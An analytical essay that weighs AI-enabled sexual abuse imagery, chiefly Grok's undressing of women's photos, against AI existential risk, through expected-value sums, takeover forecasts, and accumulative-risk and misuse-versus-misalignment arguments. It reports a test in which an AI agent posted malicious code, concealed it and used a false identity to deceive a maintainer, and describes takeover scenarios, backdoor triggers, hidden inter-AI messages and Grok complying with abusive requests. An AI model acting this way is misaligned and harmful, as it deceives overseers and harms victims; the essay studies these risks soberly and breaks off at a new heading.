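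Much the same is true of some AI-enabled abuse. Samad Badech, a computer scientist who works on language models, told Dawn that guardrails can check both what a user asks for and what the model produces. He doubted xAI's explanation that Grok had suffered a lapse, and thought the company had deliberately loosened its safeguards to win attention in a crowded market. He was inferring this from outside the company, but X did restrict the feature within weeks once governments and the public complained, which suggests it could have done so earlier. Withdrawing services can also work, as the closure of the best-known deepfake site showed.

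Companies and regulators have tried several of these remedies, usually late and with partial success. The remedies work best against careless users of hosted services and do little about open-weight models, so part of the problem may be as hard to solve as critics say alignment is.

El Louadi rates the chance of making progress on superintelligent misalignment as near zero, arguing that nobody can design controls for a machine that does not exist. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who also doubts the existential risk, compared the attempt to demanding safe turbojets in 1930 in his interview with Griffiths. But Richards and colleagues acknowledge that some of this research, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, would probably bring immediate benefits. El Louadi also rates the concentration of power, one of the paper's present harms, as hard to change, so present problems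 are not always easier to work on than distant ones.

If money should go wherever a proven remedy does the most good, it may have to go to malaria nets before work on either deepfakes or extinction risk. Thorstad would accept this conclusion, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to put sexual abuse first. They need a further reason to give abuse priority, and the most promising one is that somebody is responsible for it.

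### Justice to women and girls

A claim of justice does not depend on how many people suffer. AI-enabled sexual abuse falls mostly on women and girls. Dawn cites a Reuters count of 102 public requests in ten minutes for Grok to put someone in a bikini, most of them aimed at young women. Those who gain from the abuse, including the companies that profit from the tools, are not the people it harms. The victims are therefore entitled to protection and redress, even if someone else would benefit more from withholding them.

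Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots" (not the Melanie Mitchell quoted above), made part of this argument in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The article mentions racist and sexist biases, but her point applies at least as well to sexual images. Gebru and her co-authors likewise trace harm to "the acts of people and corporations". Dawn complains that xAI, by using the phrase "safeguard lapse", presented a violation of people's rights as a technical fault and left out the victims.

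Someone who puts existential risk first can answer that extinction would kill every woman and girl too. It would kill people whom offenders have already abused, and millions of children who will never appear in a fabricated picture. They all have a claim not to be put in mortal danger by a company's decisions, and it seems arbitrary to disregard that claim because nobody can yet say who will die or when. Thorstad shares the critics' priorities, but he told Haimes that he is sceptical of objections that depend on a single very strong claim, such as that repairing present injustice outweighs every duty to the future.

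The best reply is to make the argument more modest. A company that releases a tool for making fake nude images of real people owes the victims protection, whatever anyone else does about extinction. A school or a police force has duties to a particular child that it does not have to humanity in general. Concern for the future does not justify giving victims less than these duties require. But the duties do not show that additional public money should go to victims of abuse once that minimum has been met, so they support a firm claim on some resources more than a general priority for present crimes.

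### Unreliable estimates of extinction

The argument that extinction estimates are unreliable may matter most, because much of the dispute is about what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims, and much less over values. However, guests on one technology podcast are a narrow sample, and the study compares people who disagree about the danger, not about whether abuse should come first. Arguments about justice may matter more in that second disagreement.

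On this view, governments should not restrict what people do without reasons that others can check. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, describes published probabilities of extinction as speculation made to look like measurement. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain has a long record to compare with, but nobody has such a record for extinction. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to give a useful trend, and that a trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

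In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Their short-term record therefore gives no reason to trust one group's forecasts for the end of the century over the other's.

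Some estimates also rest on arguments with gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the claim that almost any goal would lead a capable AI system to seek power. Power may well be useful for many goals, but Thorstad argues that this falls far short of showing that a system would pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. People who predict disaster need to show that an AI system would have no such restraint.

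To suggest that AI might have it, Thorstad asked a chatbot whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The chatbot said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would act, and Thorstad notes that a system with bad aims would have reason to conceal them. His broader point, that the leading arguments leave out a necessary step, does not depend on this example, but a gap in those arguments is not evidence that AI is safe.

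Aryeh Englander pointed out, in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that it is small. Critics are not always consistent about this. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", which is itself an estimate. Experts have also underestimated AI progress. The physicist Max Tegmark told Griffiths in 2023 that most AI researchers had recently thought machines were decades away from mastering language.

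Critics can reply that some policies are worthwhile however likely extinction is. Stopping a company from selling a nudification app helps its victims whether the probability of extinction is one in ten or one in a million, while a ban on advanced AI would needlessly sacrifice large benefits if the danger turned out to be imaginary. This is a good reason to act on abuse without waiting for better forecasts, but a weaker reason to neglect extinction, because modest precautions, such as outside testing of powerful models, could also be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

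Disasters short of extinction are also less speculative than the critics' division between present and future suggests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters think AI is more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. This is a forecast too, so anyone who rejects long-range estimates has to treat it with the same caution.

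Critics who demand proof of extinction risk should also apply the burden of proof consistently. Ó Ciardha and colleagues place that burden on anyone who calls synthetic abuse material harmless, and Price and Connelly ask for the same standard when everyone is a possible victim. A critic can accept the first demand and resist the second, since society loses almost nothing by banning synthetic abuse images and could lose a great deal by halting AI research. That is an argument against particular precautions, but it would not justify ignoring the risk.

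## The case for putting existential risk first

Someone can accept everything the critics say about present crimes and still argue that existential risk should come first because extinction would be far worse, it would be irreversible, and too few people are working to prevent it. Since the autumn of 2026, some researchers have added that there may be very little time left to prevent it.

### Scale

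The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument from scale in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He judges a risk by how many people it would affect, how badly, and how likely it is. He also uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second would end human history, which might otherwise continue for a billion years.

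Bostrom estimates that loss at 10<sup>16</sup> human lives (ten million billion) or more, if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives on average. Bostrom's *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013) gives ten billion for the same calculation, which is a hundred times too high, but the argument hardly depends on the exact figure.

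Bostrom uses this to derive a rule he calls "maxipok": maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole, and accepts that other moral aims exist.

The huge numbers depend on assuming that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today, and that creating additional happy people is good. Thorstad notes that some philosophers deny the second assumption. Bostrom argues that other moral views also give reasons to prevent extinction. On one such view, we owe some loyalty to humanity's shared project, which includes its science, traditions and hopes for a more just society. This is a good reason to care about extinction, but it does not show that extinction matters millions of times more than anything else.

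### Irreversibility

Societies usually learn to control a danger after it has hurt somebody. X restricted Grok's image editing only after the public had seen what users were doing with it. Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that societies cannot handle existential risks this way because they "allow no second chances".

To show how close people have come to nuclear war, Ord describes an incident on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The captain, under attack from American depth charges and out of radio contact, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough on the group's three other submarines. But this one happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, who refused.

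The harm from a sexual image can also be permanent for the person it depicts, since copies may circulate for the rest of her life. But people can still learn from her case and protect other children, whereas extinction would leave nobody to protect.

Bostrom admits that getting precautions right the first time is "a tall order". He warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that a clumsy attempt to prevent existential risk could increase it. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports acting early, but also choosing the action carefully.

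### Neglect

An additional researcher or pound may achieve more on a neglected problem than in a crowded field. Ord estimated that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks, according to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). Before turning to existential risk, Ord worked on global poverty and helped start a movement of people who give at least a tenth of their income to charity. He came to think that the risks to humanity's future were as urgent as present suffering and "even more neglected".

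Bostrom's explanation for the neglect of existential risk is partly economic. When a country pays to reduce the risk of extinction, most of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born, who cannot pay, vote or sue. He also thinks existential risk attracts little sympathy because it has no identifiable victims and "no heart-rending images of child casualties".

The ice cream comparison is six years old and covers every existential risk, not just AI. AI companies have since begun to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, and outside organisations review some of them. The reported size of Grok's safety team suggests that work on present crimes can be neglected too. Whether work is neglected therefore needs to be checked separately for each kind of work.

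### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price returned to the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title summarizes the view he had already defended with Connelly, that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. Price disclosed in an earlier version (2023) that he had been Academic Director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so he is not neutral.

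Price's main point is about the burden of proof. A criminal court acquits when it is in doubt, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. An emergency room does the opposite with chest pain, treating many people who turn out to be well, because sending home one person with a heart attack could kill them. Price thinks the risk of extinction should be treated like the risk of a heart attack. Since leading AI scientists have given warnings, he argues, anyone who wants to set them aside needs a very strong case. He thinks *Nature*'s editors did not have one and could not have had one.

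Price accepts that estimates of the probability of extinction are rough, and he does not claim that extinction is likely. The Challenger engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

This is a convincing reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not show that preventing extinction should come first. Price himself wants one community to work on short-term and long-term risks together, and he calls the recent polarisation a "wholly unnecessary distraction". A government would also need to know how much its money could achieve against each risk before ranking them.

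### A worked example

Suppose that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

The figure of 80 million deaths is an average of two outcomes, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies and a 99 percent chance that nobody does. Using an average makes it possible to compare spending on reducing this risk with other uses of money.

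If a programme of research and regulation reduced the chance from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it would save 8 million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8 billion). This calculation leaves out future generations, so it does not depend on Bostrom's larger numbers.

The result depends heavily on the size of the cut. The table assumes the programme costs $1 billion. The second row matches Thorstad's figure of about $5,000 for saving a life from preventable disease.

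| Effect on the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.1 percentage points | 8,000,000 | $125 |
| Falls by 0.0025 points | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| Falls by 0.0001 points (a thousand times less than in the first row) | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| Equally likely to fall or rise by 0.1 points | 0 | No finite figure |

If the programme works as well as the first row assumes, it is 40 times as cost-effective as preventing disease, but if its effect is a thousand times smaller, it is only one twenty-fifth as cost-effective. Nobody has measured the effect of any such programme, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since a world that survives looks much the same whether or not the programme helped.

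The last row matters because well-meant work can backfire. Better alignment might make AI more useful to a terrorist, and a pause by careful companies might let a careless one catch up. If nobody can tell whether a programme raises or lowers the risk, multiplying its effect by 8 billion people gives no reason to fund it.

Counting future generations changes the third row greatly. A cut of 0.0001 percentage points is one in a million, and a millionth of 10<sup>16</sup> lives is ten billion. So people who accept Bostrom's assumptions can be very unsure how much their work achieves, as long as they are confident that it helps on balance, whereas people who count only the living need much better evidence that a programme works.

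### What a count of deaths leaves out

Nearly all victims of sexual abuse imagery survive, so a count of deaths leaves out the harm done to them, except where the abuse leads to suicide. That harm includes shame and years of fear that a stranger will recognise them. The count also does not reflect that somebody chose to do this to them, or that most of the victims are women and girls.

Economists might deal with the first problem by converting other harms into fractions of a life. If severe abuse destroyed a tenth of the value of a victim's life, preventing 8,000 expected deaths would be worth as much as protecting 80,000 people from such abuse. With the more optimistic figure of 8 million deaths, the equivalent would be 80 million people. But the tenth is arbitrary, and many people would refuse to measure a child's abuse this way. The conversion also leaves out the wrong that the offender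 committed, as distinct from the suffering it caused.

Bostrom's scheme counts more than deaths. His most severe category, "crushing", includes a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, and he mentions that some theories consider certain conditions worse than death. A victim of prolonged abuse could therefore belong in the same category of severity as someone who dies. But she would still be only one person, and Bostrom separates existential risks from other risks by the number of people affected.

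A death count also understates the harm on the other side, because it misses any existential catastrophe that leaves people alive but powerless.

### Warnings in late 2026

For most of this argument's history, its supporters warned of dangers that might be decades away, but some now think those dangers could be much closer. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

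He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and decide what happens on Earth, and that people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but did not equate it with extinction. Even if everybody survived, he said, it would be a kind of end to human self-determination.

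A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless developers slow down. He thinks no single current approach to alignment is more likely than not to keep such a system under control.

He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, if they later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal their work and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought better security would take months, possibly six to 12. If he is right about both periods, companies that wait for clearer signs of danger will not have time to prepare. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI,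 and acknowledged that few people share his view.

Christiano's evidence included how a Claude agent, built by the AI company Anthropic, behaved in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Field reports that the agent posted malicious code on a site where programmers share software, hid what it had done, and used a false identity to persuade a human maintainer that its request was reasonable. This shows that a current system will deceive people to complete a task, but it is far from showing that such a system could take control of a country or would try to.

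METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, was more cautious when it examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that low risk was the best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

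This finding is reassuring about the summer of 2026 but worrying about what comes next, because the models' limited ability is the one protection that disappears as they improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Readers cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

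Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios of how AI might develop. They disagree about how likely AI systems are to enter a feedback loop, improving AI research so quickly that years of progress take months, even without more computer chips. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years and said the evidence did not justify more. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

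Erdil's figures concern how fast AI will advance, while Christiano's 10 percent is the chance that AI takes over, so the two are not directly comparable. But even Erdil's forecast is still worrying. If there is a 10 percent chance of such rapid progress, and we assume for illustration that one in ten such episodes ends in takeover, the overall chance is 1 percent, the same as in the worked example. Patel notes that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a serious plan in either case.

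The doubts about extinction estimates apply to all these forecasts. The warnings are still a good reason to prepare quickly, because if a forecast said 2040 and events came sooner, there would be no time to correct the mistake.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Bostrom calculates that, if the future at stake is large enough, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion lives. That reasoning has the uncomfortable consequence that no ordinary good could ever compete with reducing existential risk, and that a government should ignore abused children whenever someone describes a large enough disaster.

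Philosophers call a related puzzle Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises to save a million billion lives if you hand over your wallet. You think there is a one in a billion chance that the promise is true, so handing over the wallet saves a million lives in expectation. Nearly everyone would keep the wallet, but it is hard to explain why within a theory that adds up expected value. Bostrom acknowledges that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for such theories.

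Price answers that the puzzle has little to do with AI, because experts' probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". Someone who believes Christiano's 10 percent, or even 1 percent, does not need Bostrom's astronomical numbers to care about the risk.

This answers only half of the objection. The chance of disaster may be large while the chance that any one law or donation prevents it is tiny. Public safety measures are often worthwhile despite such small odds. A single aircraft inspection almost never prevents a crash, and airlines are still right to pay for it. But airlines know from long experience that inspections work. The effect of a law or donation on AI risk is largely a guess, and multiplying it by 8 billion people doesn't make it more reliable.

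Bostrom also argues that very small estimates deserve distrust because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose a study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the study contains a serious error, in which case the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 times the study's estimate. This is a fair reason not to dismiss small risks confidently, but critics can apply the same reasoning to the chance that a safety programme does harm.

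### Adding up harms

In all these sums, two deaths count as twice as bad as one. Bostrom says he is assuming this, and some moral theories reject it. They hold that we should compare people's claims one at a time, and that many small claims cannot outweigh one grave claim.

In the worked example, the programme lowers each person's chance of being killed by 0.1 percentage points. A child whom the police could certainly rescue from abuse has a much stronger claim to help than any one of the 8 billion people made slightly safer. If we refuse to add those people's claims together, we should help the child.

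The obvious reply is that the same reasoning would forbid many sensible policies. A speed limit, for example, makes each person only slightly safer, and nobody knows in advance whose life it will save. And if the disaster happened, its victims would be dead, not just exposed to a slightly higher risk, and each would have had as grave a claim as anybody.

Refusing to add harms together can also favour the existential side. Someone who thinks no number of small thefts could outweigh a death will also deny that any number of minor frauds could outweigh extinction. On a more moderate view, we can add harms together if each is roughly as serious as the harm we are weighing them against. This view seems the most plausible, and under it the severe abuse of a child and a death are close enough in seriousness to compare. We then have to consider the number of victims and the chance of preventing each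 harm.

### Duties to present victims

Many people feel a duty to help a child who is suffering now, even if reducing existential risk would do more expected good. Bostrom does not dismiss this view. Asked whether we should help people in need today or reduce existential risk, he writes that "the easy answer would be to say that we should do both", and that this may be correct. He says that existential risk becomes the dominant priority only under certain moral assumptions, which are widely but not universally accepted. He also limits the claim to morally permissible methods, so a company could not use it to justify selling a nudification app and spending the profits on AI safety.

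Supporters can also point out that society already pays for police to investigate abuse, courts to punish it and child protection services to look after victims. Price observed in 2024 that there were no comparable institutions for AI's existential risks. Courts could not fill the gap, because they mostly act after a crime and would not exist after extinction. An extra pound might therefore do more good if spent on existential risk, even if total spending on ordinary crime remains much larger.

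This reply is reasonable about new money, but it assumes that the existing institutions work. They did little for the girl in Louisiana when she asked for help, and Ofcom's investigation of X was still unfinished in October. Police forces built for older crimes may need new staff and skills before they can deal with fabricated images. Some institutions for existential risk also now exist, although a reviewer like METR has no legal powers and sees only what the company agrees to show it.

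## The case that present crimes and existential risk are one problem

Some people think it is a mistake to rank AI-enabled crime against existential risk, because the two are parts of one problem. Some of them say that careless companies cause both dangers, and others say that many smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. A third argument is that misuse and misalignment become hard to tell apart once AI systems act on their own. People often conflate these claims, but anyone can accept one without the others.

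### Careless companies

Yoshua Bengio, commenting on Grok in The Guardian in January 2026, argued that companies create both kinds of danger when they release products without adequate safeguards. *When Guardrails Collapse*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, attributes the Grok episode to a commercial race in which companies release more capable models with fewer safety checks and smaller oversight teams. If that is right, the same pressure that led xAI to neglect the women in users' photographs could lead a company to neglect the danger of losing control of its AI.

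Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (2026) says the common cause is instead that nobody can reliably control what an AI system learns in training. It argues that if Elon Musk cannot stop Grok from undressing people in images even after a public backlash, nobody should expect to control an AI that is smarter than humans.

Grok's image editing is poor evidence that present crimes and existential risk are one problem. Grok did what its users asked, and xAI's late, incomplete restrictions suggest that the company did not try very hard to prevent abuse, rather than that it tried and failed. A better example is from July 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages. Chicago Policy Review also cites evidence that xAI tried to make Grok reflect Musk's opinions, but that Grok often contradicted them.

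Fines could make a negligent company more careful about both dangers, but if the cause is that nobody yet knows how to control AI systems, fines won't provide a method.

Neglect also explains only some of the harm. OpenAI filtered sexual content out of the training data for DALL-E 2, yet it is one of the companies racing to build more powerful AI. The people who sell nudification apps cause a great deal of abuse, and they do it deliberately, because their product is made for abuse. But they are not building anything that could escape human control.

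Even if the two problems have the same cause, they may need different remedies. A landlord who neglects repairs may be to blame for both a leaking roof and a gas explosion. Fining him might prevent some of each, but his tenants would still need a roofer for one and a gas engineer for the other. Chicago Policy Review recommends that US law require outside testing of leading models for catastrophic risks and make developers liable for harm their models cause. Liability might have given xAI a reason to protect the women in the photographs. Tests for catastrophic risk would probably have missed the problem, because they are designed to detect much larger dangers.

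Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is researching technical ways to reduce intentional misuse and loss of human control together (Fortune, 2025). It is building a system called Scientist AI to act as a guardrail on AI agents. Scientist AI estimates the probability that an answer is correct instead of giving definite answers. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Goldman (2026) reported that by January 2026 new research had made Bengio more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin".

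xAI could have used ordinary safeguards on Grok in December 2025 and apparently chose not to. The most convincing part of the common-cause argument is that the Grok episode gives reason to doubt that companies will adopt safety measures voluntarily, and this doubt applies as much to preventing extinction as to preventing sexual images.

### How smaller harms might add up

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that there is another possibility, called accumulative risk. In this scenario, smaller disruptions build up and interact, and society becomes less able to recover from each one, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

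Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash and riots spread. People distrust one another too much to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She does not estimate how likely this scenario is.

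In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and the combined result will be an existential catastrophe. He describes the pathways to catastrophe as speculative and aims only to show that they deserve study, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail without expecting each to happen.

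In his account, the harms are connected because they use up society's capacity to respond. During the worst periods of the Covid pandemic, British health services had little capacity to spare for anything else. Frequent AI-enabled attacks could overload other institutions in the same way, and disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. Rich people might do little about it, since they can pay for private hospitals and gated communities.

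Bales thinks this could end in an existential catastrophe even if civilisation does not collapse. A small group could gain lasting control over everyone else, or people could gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they could not take them back. A weakened society would also find it harder to notice and stop a misaligned AI trying to seize power, so an AI takeover that would fail today might succeed.

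*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. The paper argues that existing AI is already a risk factor, partly because it damages the information people rely on. Deepfakes can persuade people of things that never happened, and they let a guilty person dismiss a genuine recording as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend".

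None of these three works discusses sexual abuse imagery, and none has data on policing or courts. The deepfakes they describe are mainly political. Anyone who wants to connect abuse and fraud to existential risk has to make most of the argument themselves.

### From abuse images to collapse, step by step

The connection could run through the police and courts as follows.

1. Abuse images and fraud create more victims and more work for investigators. The evidence for this is good, at least for realistic abuse images, which police have to check for real children in need of rescue.
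2. The extra work leaves police less able to help other victims. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the organisations that describe the problem have not measured any delays.
3. Victims and their families stop trusting the authorities. The Louisiana case suggests how this could happen, but it remains a conjecture that such cases have lowered trust across a whole society.
4. People stop trusting genuine evidence, and courts convict fewer guilty people. There is evidence for part of this. Even IWF analysts sometimes struggle to tell synthetic images from real ones, and fraudsters who imitate a relative's voice give people a reason to doubt real calls. The effect on courts is a conjecture.
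5. Distrust weakens the response to a major emergency. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to false claims about Covid and vaccines, which spread widely on social media when governments needed public cooperation. That is evidence about medical misinformation. It is a conjecture that sexual images or fraud would have a similar effect.
6. The emergency causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This is entirely conjecture.

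Suppose, just for illustration, that the first step has happened and that each of the other five has an even chance of following from the one before. The chance of reaching the end is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent, which would be alarming. If each step has a one in ten chance instead, the result is one in 100,000. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these figures, although one is more than 3,000 times the other. Neither figure shows how much AI-enabled crime adds to the danger, because distrust and emergencies have many other causes.

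Abuse might also damage institutions even if the police do not fail. Sexual deepfakes of politicians mostly depict women, and some girls already keep a lower profile online to protect themselves. If women gave up political careers for the same reason, legislatures would lose capable people. This route needs fewer steps, but it too leads only to weaker government, which is still far from extinction.

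Many societies have lived with high crime and widespread distrust of the police for decades without collapsing. Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now so interconnected that a failure in one place can quickly become global, as Covid did. But Covid is a better example of a fast-spreading shock than of a lasting collapse. Connections between countries also helped people recover, since scientists shared data and companies shipped vaccines abroad.

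Bales has a better answer to the objection about crime, because his argument only requires crime to occupy people and institutions that would otherwise be preventing something worse, not to bring society down. This is plausible, but it makes crime one of many demands on them, and probably not the largest. Bales himself suggests starting with the concentration of power.

Harm can also strengthen institutions. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might encourage careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. Something like this may have happened in 2026, when the sexualised images on X led regulators to open investigations. Bales expects the damaging interactions to dominate in the worst scenarios, though those are the scenarios he set out to study.

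The argument also depends on how much time there is. Bales assumes that AI will change society slowly enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools. If Christiano is right that a takeover could come within three years, a gradual loss of trust in the courts may have little time to matter.

Even if crime contributes to existential risk, Kasirzadeh wants governments to have two kinds of policy. She recommends central controls, similar to those on nuclear weapons, for a sudden disaster caused by superintelligent AI, and a network of bodies for harms that accumulate. Each body would watch one sector and share what it learns with the others, as financial regulators do.

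### When AI agents act for criminals

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He pointed out that people have mostly used AI as a tool, but as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something by itself. After that first instruction, it may behave just like a system that decided to do harm on its own.

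He argues that much of the technical work is therefore the same. Monitoring what an AI does takes many of the same tools as monitoring what users ask it for. Some AI systems might behave well until a particular signal makes them misbehave, and detecting this is a similar problem whether the system developed a hidden aim in training or somebody planted the signal deliberately. One AI could also send another a hidden message that makes it misbehave, much as people use "jailbreaks" (inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules).

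Ngo thinks that who is behind a harm matters more to governments than whether a person or a machine started it. Keeping powerful models closed might stop terrorists from making a biological weapon. But a state with a weapons programme would have such models anyway, and open ones might help everybody else defend themselves. He suggests the category of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. Defenders often wouldn't need to know which of its members was in charge.

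Ngo brings together the two routes to catastrophe, misuse and misalignment, but connects neither to ordinary crime. The argument works quite well for large disasters but leaves out most of the crimes that individuals commit. A boy who nudifies a classmate's photograph or a fraudster who wants money is not trying to seize power.

Who gave the first instruction also matters to victims and courts. A court can punish a person, and the fear of prison deters some people, but it is not clear what would deter an AI system. Still, some crimes will be hard to classify. For example, a fraudster who intends to steal might tell an agent to get money from a list of people, and the agent might decide on its own to blackmail them with fabricated nude pictures. For mixed cases, Shah and colleagues expect that developers should still combine the remedies for each part.

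Responsibility can be hard to assign even when nobody intends a crime. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a businessman, Bob, who buys an AI system to plan his company's strategy. The system will save his business, and he buys it even though he suspects that if everyone does the same, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. The outcome is partly misuse, because Bob knowingly chose it, and partly misalignment, because the AI systems end up with a future that suits their goals. It may also be an accident on the part of the legislators who left the decision to him.

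Better alignment can make misuse easier, which is an objection to treating misuse and misalignment as one problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that this conflict depends on whom the system is aligned with. When Grok altered a photograph to make a woman appear undressed, it served the user who asked and disregarded the woman. A system that gave proper weight to the interests of everyone its actions affect would have refused. It would also refuse to help a dictator, and would not itself try to disempower humanity.

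Giving AI models concern for people could in principle prevent both sexual abuse images and an AI takeover, but it would not be enough in practice. Someone who wanted to sell a nudification app could fine-tune a well-behaved open-weight model to remove its concern for the person in the picture.

### Victims as a "risk factor"

It is troubling to call the sexual abuse of a child a risk factor for human extinction. Doing so suggests that her suffering matters because of what it might lead to, and it uses her case to support a cause she may not share. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen avoid the crudest version of this mistake by saying that AI systems affect existential risk "over and above the harms they are inflicting on present society", so the existing harms still count in full.

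The difficulty returns when someone has to set priorities. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank AI's effects by how many sources of existential risk each one influences, though they warn that such comparisons are speculative. Tensions between states rank as especially important. A government that used this method might put a fabricated video of a president ahead of thousands of fabricated pictures of schoolgirls, because the video could start a war.

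The accumulative view also spreads responsibility across many people. Shah and colleagues use the term "structural risks" for harms that emerge from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented. Sexual abuse is usually different, because a particular person made the image and often a particular company sold the tool. Treating the abuse mainly as part of a global trend could make them seem less culpable than they are.

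Supporters of the one-problem view can reply that an act may be wrong in itself and also have wider consequences. Governments punish officials who take bribes, for example, both because taking a bribe is wrong and because bribery weakens the state. The comparison is fair as long as the protection of victims does not depend on the wider consequences. The girl in Louisiana would have the same claim to help even if abuse images added nothing to existential risk.

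## How much sexual abuse AI has added

The case for prioritizing AI-enabled sexual abuse is stronger if AI has created many victims who would not otherwise have been abused. Nobody has counted these victims. Most of the figures that newspapers and politicians quote come from the IWF and NCMEC, which count reports and files, and a steep rise in either can mean much less than it seems to.

### What the IWF and NCMEC count

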